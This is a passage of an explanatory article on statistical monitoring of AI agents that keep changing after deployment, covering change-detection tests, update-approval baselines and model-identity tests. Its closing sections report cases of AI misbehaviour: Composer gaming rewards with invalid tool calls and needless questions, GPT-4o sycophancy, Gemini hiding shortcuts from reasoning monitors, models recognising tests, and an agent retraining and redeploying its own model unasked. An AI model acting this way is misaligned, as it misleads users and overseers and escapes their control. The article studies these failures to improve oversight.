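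After a lasting change, however, a recent spot check forecasts better than the all-time mean. The agent that jumped from 0.1% to 1% will probably still be at 1% next week, and its all-time mean will be far too low. A single spot check cannot distinguish a lasting change from the peak of a cycle, but earlier checks at other phases can. If the operator freezes the agent today, its policy stops changing, so a sufficiently precise spot check is the right forecast even if the policy was cycling until yesterday.

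### Judging a learner on its worst stretch

Learning theory has a measure that corresponds to looking through every possible window at once. Hazan and Seshadhri (2009), in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, defined it as the largest regret over any unbroken stretch of rounds:

$$\max_{1\le a\le b\le T}\left\{\sum_{t=a}^{b}f_t(x_t)-\min_{x}\sum_{t=a}^{b}f_t(x)\right\},$$

where $f_t(x_t)$ is the learner's loss in round $t$. They called it adaptive regret, and many later authors call it interval regret. The best fixed choice may be different for each stretch, so good results in one period cannot make up for bad ones in another.

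In their example, a learner predicts a number that is +1 for the first half of the run and −1 for the second. The learner always predicts the mean of the past values, and its loss is the squared error. Over 1,000 rounds, the best fixed prediction is 0, with a total loss of 1,000. The learner loses almost nothing in the first half and about 1,000 in the second, so its ordinary regret is 2 or 3. But always predicting −1 in the second half would have lost nothing, so the regret over that half is about 1,000. An all-time mean on a dashboard has the same problem. In a related report, *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Decision Problems*, Hazan and Seshadhri show that existing regret-minimising algorithms converge to the average of the locally best solutions, which may be a poor choice in every period.

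Hazan and Seshadhri's remedy is to run many copies of a learner, each started at a different time and using only the data that arrives after it starts, and to give more weight to copies that have recently done well. After a change, a newer copy soon outperforms the older ones. With this method, regret on every stretch grows only as $\log^2T$ for losses such as the squared error. Hazan and Seshadhri tested the idea on portfolios of 5 to 25 stocks from the S&P 500 over 1,000 trading days. The adaptive version earned one to two percentage points more per year than the same algorithm without the extra copies.

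For more general losses, the best achievable bound on this measure grows as $\sqrt T$. Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, point out that such a bound is meaningless for short stretches. If the loss in each round is at most 1, regret over 100 rounds can never exceed 100, so a bound of 100 after 10,000 rounds gives no information about a stretch that short. They instead require regret on every stretch of length $\tau$ to be close to the best possible for a run of that length, typically about $\sqrt\tau$.

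Their algorithm starts copies on blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Any stretch can be divided into such blocks, and only ten copies are running in round 1,000. The guarantee is still loose because it contains a term of $40\log(b+1)\sqrt\tau$ for a stretch of $\tau$ rounds that ends in round $b$. After a million rounds, it is informative only for stretches of several hundred thousand rounds. Later work has tightened the bounds. *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that also becomes small on stretches where the loss functions change little, even if they change sharply at other times.

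Low interval regret does not prove that a policy has settled. In matching pennies with turn-taking, regret stays bounded on every interval even though both players keep cycling. Cai and colleagues show that low regret on every interval implies low dynamic regret, and hence policies that are mostly close to equilibrium, if the total change in the losses also grows more slowly than the number of rounds. That condition fails in matching pennies because each player's losses depend on the other's policy, which keeps changing. An interval that contains whole cycles averages them out, as a dashboard window does.

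Daniely and colleagues prove that no algorithm can be strongly adaptive if the learner sees only the result of the action it took, as most deployed agents do. To keep its regret low while one action remains best, a learner must try the others only rarely, so it can easily miss a short period in which one of them becomes better.

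## Statistical tests for a change in the current policy

Real readings are noisy, and a short recent period contains few episodes to average over, while a longer one includes older versions of the agent. Statistical tests can't remove this tradeoff, but the operator can use them to calculate how many episodes a conclusion requires and how many false alarms they have to accept.

### How much a short record can show

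If an agent fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This drops below 5% once $np$ exceeds $\ln 20\approx 3$. After $n$ episodes without a failure, an operator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. At 1,000 episodes a day, one day without a failure shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 30 days without a failure.

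If the agent changed during the record, the bound applies to its average failure rate over the record. For example, 3,000 episodes without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% on the average. If only the last 300 came from the current version, the upper bound on that version's rate is 1%.

Detecting a rise from a known rate $p_0$ to a higher rate $p_1$ takes about

$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

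episodes. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real rise), $z_\alpha=1.645$ and $z_\beta=0.842$. Telling 0.2% from 0.1% then takes about 8,000 episodes. An unchanged agent would fail in about 8 of them and a changed one in about 16, and the operator would raise the alarm at 13 or more. If the old rate also has to come from a sample, the test needs about 18,500 episodes from each version. Rates ten times lower need ten times as many.

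At 1,000 episodes a day, the smaller test takes eight days. If the agent updates daily, those episodes come from eight policies, and the test can only compare the policies' average rate with the old rate.

### The CUSUM test

A test with a fixed sample size gives no answer until the sample is complete. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published in 1954, gives one after every episode. The operator chooses an acceptable rate $p_0$, a rate $p_1$ worth detecting and a threshold $h$, and then repeats three steps:

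1. Score the episode by how much likelier its result is under $p_1$ than under $p_0$. A failure scores $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ and a clean episode scores $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$, which is negative.
2. Add the score $\ell_t$ to the running sum, but never let the sum fall below zero: $S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ell_t)$.
3. Raise the alarm if $S_t$ reaches $h$.

With $p_0=0.1\%$ and $p_1=0.2\%$, a failure adds 0.693 and a clean episode subtracts 0.001, so it takes about 692 clean episodes to cancel one failure. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review, explains why this works: the average score is negative before the change and positive after it. Here it goes from −0.00031 to +0.00039 per episode. The second number is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old distributions of results,

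$$D=p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+(1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer, but the sum takes longer to reach it after a real change. If false alarms are $\gamma$ episodes apart on average, the delay is roughly $\ln\gamma/D$, according to the standard approximation in *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023). For one false alarm per million episodes, the delay is $13.8/0.000387$, or about 36,000 episodes. At 1,000 episodes a day, the agent would run at twice its old failure rate for more than a month.

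This approximation is meant for very rare false alarms and is pessimistic here. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ is always high enough. In this example that threshold, $h=13.8$, is far too high, because false alarms would come about four billion episodes apart. A threshold that matches the target more closely cuts the delay to about a third.

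| Episodes between false alarms | Threshold $h$ | Average delay in detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.3 | 6,700 episodes |
| 1 million | 5.5 | 12,400 episodes |
| 10 million | 7.8 | 18,400 episodes |

Making false alarms ten times rarer thus adds about 6,000 episodes of delay. The delay needed to keep false alarms rare also depends on how many tests the operator runs. Fifty separate tests for fifty kinds of failure, each with one false alarm per million episodes, would together produce one every 20,000. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews methods designed for many streams of data at once.

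CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay of any test with the same average time between false alarms. This result assumes that episodes are independent, that the operator knows the failure rates before and after the change, and that the change lasts. If the failure rate rises but stays below about 0.144%, the average score in this example stays negative, and only a chance cluster of failures will trigger an alarm.

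A cycling policy violates the assumption that the change lasts. Suppose an agent alternates between 0% and 0.2%, so its average stays at 0.1%. If each phase lasts 20,000 episodes, the sum rises by about 7.7 in a bad phase, usually enough to pass the threshold of 5.5. The preceding safe phase doesn't prevent this, because the sum cannot go below zero. But if each phase lasts 7,000 episodes, the sum rises by only about 2.7 before the next safe phase returns it to zero, so the test will usually miss the cycle.

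### Confidence sequences

CUSUM requires the operator to decide in advance how large a rise in the failure rate to look for. The operator can instead estimate the failure rate as data arrive and raise an alarm when the estimate is clearly too high. Ordinary confidence intervals are unsuitable for this because they are valid only at a sample size fixed beforehand, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out. An operator who checks every day and stops at the first alarming result has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

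In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated tosses of a coin with a 60% chance of heads and calculated an ordinary lower bound for that chance, with a permitted error of 10%. At any one sample size, the bound was wrong about as often as permitted. When they recalculated it as the tosses came in, up to 1,000 of them, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

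A confidence sequence avoids this problem by holding at all times simultaneously. If $L_t$ is the lower bound on the risk $R$ after $t$ observations, then

$$\Pr\left[\text{there is some } t\ge 1 \text{ with } R<L_t\right]\le\delta .$$

The bound is wider than an ordinary one at any given moment, but an operator can check it as often as desired.

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor a deployed model by first calculating an upper bound on its error rate from test data collected before release. They then keep a confidence sequence for its error rate in use, and raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the pre-release upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. In one test, they trained a network to read handwritten digits, set the tolerance to ten percentage points, and distorted the images in several ways. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently triggered the alarm, because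 the other distortions did not reduce the network's accuracy enough.

A drawback of this guarantee is that, when an agent's error rate varies over time, the test concerns the running mean of all error rates since monitoring began. For the agent with the alternating weeks, this mean never exceeds the 1% limit, so the test is designed not to raise an alarm, however much data it gets.

To detect a change in the current policy, a monitor can start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of $\delta$, false alarms come at least $1/\delta$ steps apart on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method and shows that it detects larger rises in risk sooner.

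*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach of Podkopaev and Ramdas to image classifiers that update themselves in use without being given the correct answers. The monitor uses a model's uncertainty as a sign of likely error. After each update, it recalibrates this link using 1,000 labelled images from before release. When images suddenly became very noisy, the monitor raised the alarm within 25 steps for every updating method tested. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving every image the same label, even though it relied on that model's own uncertainty. For methods that update only the last layer of the network, uncertainty was a poor guide to error, and the monitor needed a different signal.

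Schirmer and colleagues allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm and still warn that the delays may be too long where late detection would have serious consequences. Their test is also based on the running mean, so it would fail to detect the alternating agent.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the risk exceeds the limit at any single time. Their method works like a series of bets. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets that the next loss $z_t$, between 0 and 1, will exceed the limit $\epsilon$. With stakes $\lambda_i$, the money after $t$ rounds is

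$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\epsilon)\right).$$

If the expected loss never exceeds the limit, the bettor's money has at most a $\delta$ chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$, so the operator raises the alarm when it does. With a limit of 1% and a stake of 1.01, each unsafe action doubles the money and each safe one reduces it by about 1%. The logarithm of the money is then a CUSUM statistic without the floor at zero.

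Without that floor, a safe period can prevent the test from detecting a later bad one. If the alternating agent takes 1,000 actions a week, the first safe week reduces the bettor's money to about 1/26,000 of a unit. A typical bad week then multiplies it by about 50, but it is still far below the 20 units needed for an alarm at $\delta=5\%$. A fresh test at the start of the bad week would usually have detected the breach. The method also lets stakes depend on past results, so a bettor who had noticed the pattern could bet nothing in safe weeks.

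*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies this kind of alarm to AI agents that use tools. An operator can check the alarm after each document retrieval, tool call or batch of runs. All of these methods depend on someone or something judging whether an action was harmful, and expert judgements are expensive. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines many machine-made labels with a few true labels and still limits false alarms.

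### Which version to compare with

An operator also has to choose a baseline for judging each update. Suppose an update passes if the agent's unsafe rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points from the previous version. An agent that starts at 0.5% and gets worse by 0.09 points per update will pass ten times in a row and reach 1.4%.

Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A series of new drugs, each only slightly worse than the last, can end up much worse than the original. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version was acceptable if it was no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

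In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures alternating. In another, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then switched between worsening and improving every ten rounds. The table gives the average sensitivity of the final approved version over 50 runs. Specificity was almost the same.

| A new version must be acceptable compared with | Steady decline | Rise, then repeated falls and rises |
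|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| (No updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% |

The moving baseline let the software lose seven points through updates that each looked acceptable. The fixed baseline prevented this, but in the second simulation it allowed much of the earlier improvement to be lost. It approved about 43 versions on average, because almost any version looked acceptable compared with a weak first version. A fixed reference policy therefore stops an agent from drifting below its original standard, but allows it to cycle anywhere above that standard.

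Comparing each proposal with every version approved so far handled both cases. Feng and colleagues also limited the total chance of a bad approval over each stretch of 15 rounds, because errors accumulate over repeated tests. Progress was slower as a result. When each proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3%, compared with 77.1% for the moving baseline and 79.0% for approving everything.

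The guarantee also requires conditions stable enough that a version that is better now will stay better. When Feng and colleagues made the versions' relative merits change over time, the strictest rule ended at 63%, while the first version would have scored 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies this problem.

Testing against a narrow margin requires a lot of data. If two versions both have an unsafe rate of 1%, showing with 80% power that the new one is no more than 0.1 percentage points worse takes about 122,000 episodes from each. Operators therefore have a practical reason to choose wider margins, which allow versions with larger increases in the unsafe rate to pass.

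### Testing the whole policy

A single failure rate covers only the failures that someone thought to count. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests also requiring a learning model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that passed evaluation, with automatic re-evaluation if it moves too far. One such distance is the KL divergence of the current policy $\pi_t$ from the reference policy,

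$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. An operator with access to both sets of weights can estimate it by sampling responses from the current model and calculating how probable each model finds them.

The limit on divergence has to be extremely tight to rule out an increase in rare failures. If 0.1% of the reference model's responses are harmful, a new model can double that share with a divergence of only 0.00039, the same number that set the delay for CUSUM. Most harmless changes in wording would produce a much larger divergence. A divergence alarm is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't measure danger.

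A simpler method is to run a fixed set of prompts on every checkpoint. Differences in difficulty then cancel out, and the operator can run as many prompts as the budget allows without waiting for users. Repeated testing still needs a correction, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 92% chance of flagging an unchanged agent at least once in 50 checkpoints.

The threshold must also suit the sample size, because two small samples from the same agent differ more than two large ones. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated a monitor that compared agents' written reasoning with an approved baseline. When they set the threshold by splitting the baseline sample in half, a common shortcut, the monitor flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk tier. The false flags disappeared when they set the threshold with the same calculation that the monitor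 used in operation.

### Testing whether it is still the same model

Customers who reach a model through a provider's interface usually can't see its weights or response probabilities. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for them that needs only samples of text. It compares answers from the interface with answers from a reference, which can be published weights or the same interface at an earlier date. With $k(y,y')$ as the number of positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word), the test statistic for each prompt is

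$$\mathbb{E}\,k(y_P,y'_P)+\mathbb{E}\,k(y_Q,y'_Q)-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y_P,y_Q),$$

where $P$ is the reference and $Q$ the interface. The result is large if answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources. To find out how large it could be by chance, one can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate it.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden watermark. It was much weaker against mild compression that stores weights as 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and tested with passages from Wikipedia.

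They then tested 31 interfaces from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. No single audit cost more than a dollar, and the cheapest interface took less than two cents for all three sets of prompts. Some interfaces differed from the published weights as much as an entirely different model would. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies, whose interfaces all passed. The paper discloses this.)

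The test needs only 250 answers from each source because it is meant to detect changes that affect many answers. If a change affects one answer in a thousand, a sample of 250 has a 78% chance of containing no examples of it. A detected difference also isn't necessarily harmful. On a coding task, differences in the test statistic explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between interfaces.

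*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known models. For example, it found that one service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. The results broadly agreed with those of a separate fingerprinting method. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the prompts included in it.

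A test of identity will eventually report a difference in an agent that is supposed to keep learning, but that difference is little evidence about whether the agent is safe. The test is more useful for confirming that a supposedly frozen agent has not changed, or for detecting an update that a provider did not announce.

### Situations outside the sample

Sampling more answers to the same prompts doesn't reveal changes that appear only on other prompts. If an update changes behaviour in 1% of situations, a set of 180 prompts drawn at random from real use has a 16% chance of including none of them. This calculation doesn't apply to a set written by hand, because its prompts may be unlike the situations in which the agent changed.

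Reusing prompts adds another risk if the tests feed into training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that the agent may learn to recognise the prompts and behave more cautiously when it sees them. Narayanan and Nagaraj add that an agent's outputs can remain stable while its reasoning changes, in which case tests of outputs alone will miss the change.

### When the users have changed

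The failure rate in live use also depends on what people ask the agent to do. For example, an agent that handles coding tasks and email may fail more often on email.

| | Share of email tasks | Failures in coding | Failures in email | Failures overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.145% |
| More email, same agent | 30% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.335% |
| Less email, worse agent | 3% | 0.075% | 1.5% | 0.118% |

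In the second row, the overall rate more than doubles although the policy is the same. In the third row, the overall rate falls although the agent has become 50% worse at both kinds of task. Even a perfectly precise test of the overall rate would lead to the wrong conclusion about the agent in both cases. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) notes a similar problem in lending, where a different mix of borrowers can change the measured performance of a credit model.

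*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes the separation of these two causes as part of sequential risk monitoring. If $w(x)$ is the share of tasks of type $x$ and $r(x)$ the failure rate on them, the change in the overall rate splits into two parts:

$$\sum_x w_{\text{new}}(x)\left[r_{\text{new}}(x)-r_{\text{old}}(x)\right]+\sum_x\left[w_{\text{new}}(x)-w_{\text{old}}(x)\right]r_{\text{old}}(x).$$

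The first part comes from the agent and the second from the users. In the third row of the table they are +0.039 and −0.067 percentage points. The split works only if the request types are narrow enough. If users within the email category had moved to harder requests, the resulting change would be counted in the agent's part.

Running the reference policy on the same requests removes the need to define types. In an experiment with images that gradually became noisier, Schirmer and colleagues tracked the original classifier and one that kept updating. The original exceeded the error limit first, so the noisier images caused the failure, and updating had delayed it.

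An agent that sends emails or changes files can't carry out every task twice. The operator can instead assign each request at random to the reference policy or the current one, so that both receive the same mix of requests. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 18,500 episodes from each policy, or 37 days at 1,000 episodes a day, and the current policy couldn't change during that time. Random assignment would also miss some indirect effects. If users learn that the current agent agrees to risky requests and make more of them, both policies will receive those requests, and the comparison won't show that the agent caused the increase.

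## What deployed learning systems have shown

Most AI agents in service do not update their weights as they work. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (July 2026) describes company agents as static, with their weights, instructions and tools frozen at deployment. Improving them takes a manual round of collecting data, retraining and redeploying. The paper attributes this to missing infrastructure, not learning algorithms. Companies lack a standard format for recording an agent's work in enough detail to learn from it, a controlled way to turn that work into training data, and software that decides when to update. The paper also presents a system meant to fill part of this gap, which is an incentive to stress the gap's size. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also found that learning through weight changes during use had not reached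 frontier models at scale.

A frozen agent changes when its operator adopts a new release, and releases are now frequent. According to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic and OpenAI together released 14 flagship models in the first 265 days of 2026, one every 19 days. An operator who switched to each new Claude Opus on its release day would have moved to Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. On 15 October, that operator's 90-day average would have combined records from all three models, even though none of them had learned while deployed.

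### A model that learns when to stay silent

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does retrain models on live use, many times a week. It started with Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

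$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%.

The learning rule requires data from the policy it is about to update. Data from earlier versions can't be used, so Cursor has to deploy each new version and collect data from its users before making the next update. Users therefore use every version, not only the final one. One round of deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

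Cursor's resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, because $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$. The benefit was almost entirely fewer unwanted interruptions, which was Cursor's aim, but the acceptance rate alone could not have shown whether the model was interrupting less or had become much better at predicting edits.

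### A new coding agent every five hours

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. Collect billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current checkpoint and convert their responses into rewards.
2. Adjust all the model's weights according to those rewards.
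3. Run the new checkpoint through a set of evaluations, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, deploy it and start again.

Cursor's training loop takes about five hours, so the company can release several checkpoints a day. At one release every five hours, a one-day average covers about five checkpoints, a one-week average about 34, and a 30-day average about 144.

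Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These figures are averages over users and over the length of the test. If the training loop keeps running during a week-long test, the results for one group of users are averaged over a sequence of checkpoints.

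The third step of the loop can also miss a slow decline. Suppose an agent makes an edit in 70% of tasks and each update lowers this rate by 0.2 percentage points. To detect one such drop with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, an operator needs about 650,000 tasks from each version. After 30 days and more than a hundred approved updates, the rate would be about 41%, and the operator could detect the decline from the original version with only about 35 tasks from each. This is the bio-creep described in the previous section.

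### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to exploit flaws in the training loop, a behaviour known as reward hacking. The agent reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls in a set format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples as negative examples.

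Any statistic computed from the filtered examples would have been wrong as well. Suppose an agent fails 20 of every 100 tasks and issues a broken call on 15 of those. Filtering out those 15 leaves 85 tasks and 5 failures, a failure rate of about 6%, but 20 users in 100 still don't get what they asked for.

In the second, subtler evasion, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Asking is sometimes right, so the habit was hard to recognise as a fault. Tab's simplified reward favours making a suggestion over staying silent once the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Composer's reward had no such threshold, and Jackson and colleagues write that, left unchecked, the editing rate falls steeply. They noticed the fall by monitoring the percentage of responses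 that contained edits, and they changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

A measure of edit quality would have hidden the problem. Suppose that 60 out of 100 tasks are simple and 40 are risky, and that users keep 90% of the edits on simple tasks and half of the edits on risky ones.

| Risky tasks on which the agent asks instead of editing | Edits made | Edits kept | Share of edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
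| None | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| Half | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| All | 60 | 54 | 90% |

The ratio in the last column improves as the agent does less of its job. Cursor's first A/B measure, whether edits persist, is the same kind of ratio. The published gain could have come from the agent asking needless questions, and the persistence figure alone can't rule this out. The drop in dissatisfied messages is some evidence against it, because people who wanted code would probably complain about being asked questions instead.

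A long average would have delayed the discovery further, since the two-week lag of a 30-day mean covers some 70 checkpoints.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, calls live learning "pretty inefficient" for now. He says that Cursor teaches reasoning and tool use in simulated environments first, because users would abandon a bad model and stop supplying feedback. In simulation, a developer can also have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, whereas live use provides only one. Strange answers also do less harm in simulation, where they waste some computing time instead of spoiling a real person's work.

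Learning in simulation does not prevent reward hacking. Cursor reported in May 2026 that large-scale training on artificial tasks had led to unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5. In one type of task, the agent has to rebuild a feature removed from a working program, and it earns its reward by passing the program's tests. Jackson and colleagues argue that live learning is safer in one respect, because cheating in simulation only raises the score, while real users notice when they don't get what they need. This argument holds for failures users can see, but a user who gets a reasonable-looking question can't tell that the agent asks everyone the same kind of question to avoid risk.

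### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented failure of a deployed update was OpenAI's ordinary release of a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it passed the company's checks.

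The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that the user ratings had probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

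Before launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and A/B tests suggested that the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers, who talk to each model before release, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that measured it. The company chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and launched the new version.

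The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, and it had trained the update partly on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to get good ratings whether or not its answers have improved. More users or a longer test would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this bias. An average over users can also rise when an update pleases most of them slightly and harms a few badly.

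After the update went live, OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By Sunday evening, a 30-day mean of the behaviour would have shown only about a tenth of the actual change.

OpenAI then committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results are good. It also began adding sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations, planned an opt-in early-testing phase, and promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

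The case supports giving spot checks more weight, but it is only one case, chosen because the testers turned out to be right. How much weight their doubts deserve depends on how often they have similar doubts about updates that cause no trouble. The spot checks succeeded because the testers could notice something the other measures were not designed to record. Recency was not the reason, since all the tests were run on the same candidate model.

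### When training changes the measure

Google described a clearer example of this problem in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In the training run it describes, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This text is useful to monitors because a model that plans to cheat often writes down its plan.

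Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

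A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious wording would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence, rather than training in general. This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to deployed systems. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

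This failure differs from averaging and needs a different remedy. In the example of the alternating weeks, every weekly reading is correct, and the operator can find the problem by dividing the same record into shorter periods. In Google's run, the count of suspicious words was a reasonable guide to shortcuts at the start but a poor one at the end, so a shorter window would only have shown the misleading improvement sooner. The operator needs a second measurement that the training does not act on, such as an inspection of the solutions.

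Composer's evasions are mostly examples of this second kind of failure. Discarding invalid tool calls left out cases that the agent had learned to avoid, and so did counting only the quality of edits. User ratings were both a training signal and a test for GPT-4o.

### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluations of saved versions avoid most of the problems with live averages, provided that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This has become harder to assume. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill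 and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The 96% figure measures how often the model suspected it was being tested, not whether it changed its behaviour. Judging how well it can tell tests from real work also requires knowing how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If it had that suspicion in 90% of real tasks too, the suspicion would be a poor guide to whether a task was a test. If the rate were 1%, a model that behaved better under suspicion could pass nearly every test and still act differently with almost all its users.

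Cassano reports that Cursor's Composer model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one during training, and that when it detects a simulation, it tries tricks that have earned it rewards there. In this case the model behaves worse in simulation, so a test could make it look less safe than it is in use. An operator therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse than the test result.

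### Updates that nobody ordered

Cursor and OpenAI each decided when to change their models, and each had a step at which it could stop a bad version. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, shows that an agent can bypass such a step. In controlled experiments, Irregular used one open model to run an application and to power the coding agent that maintained it. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem. The agent retrained the shared model and deployed the new version, though it had not been told to train or replace a model. This also changed future copies of the agent.

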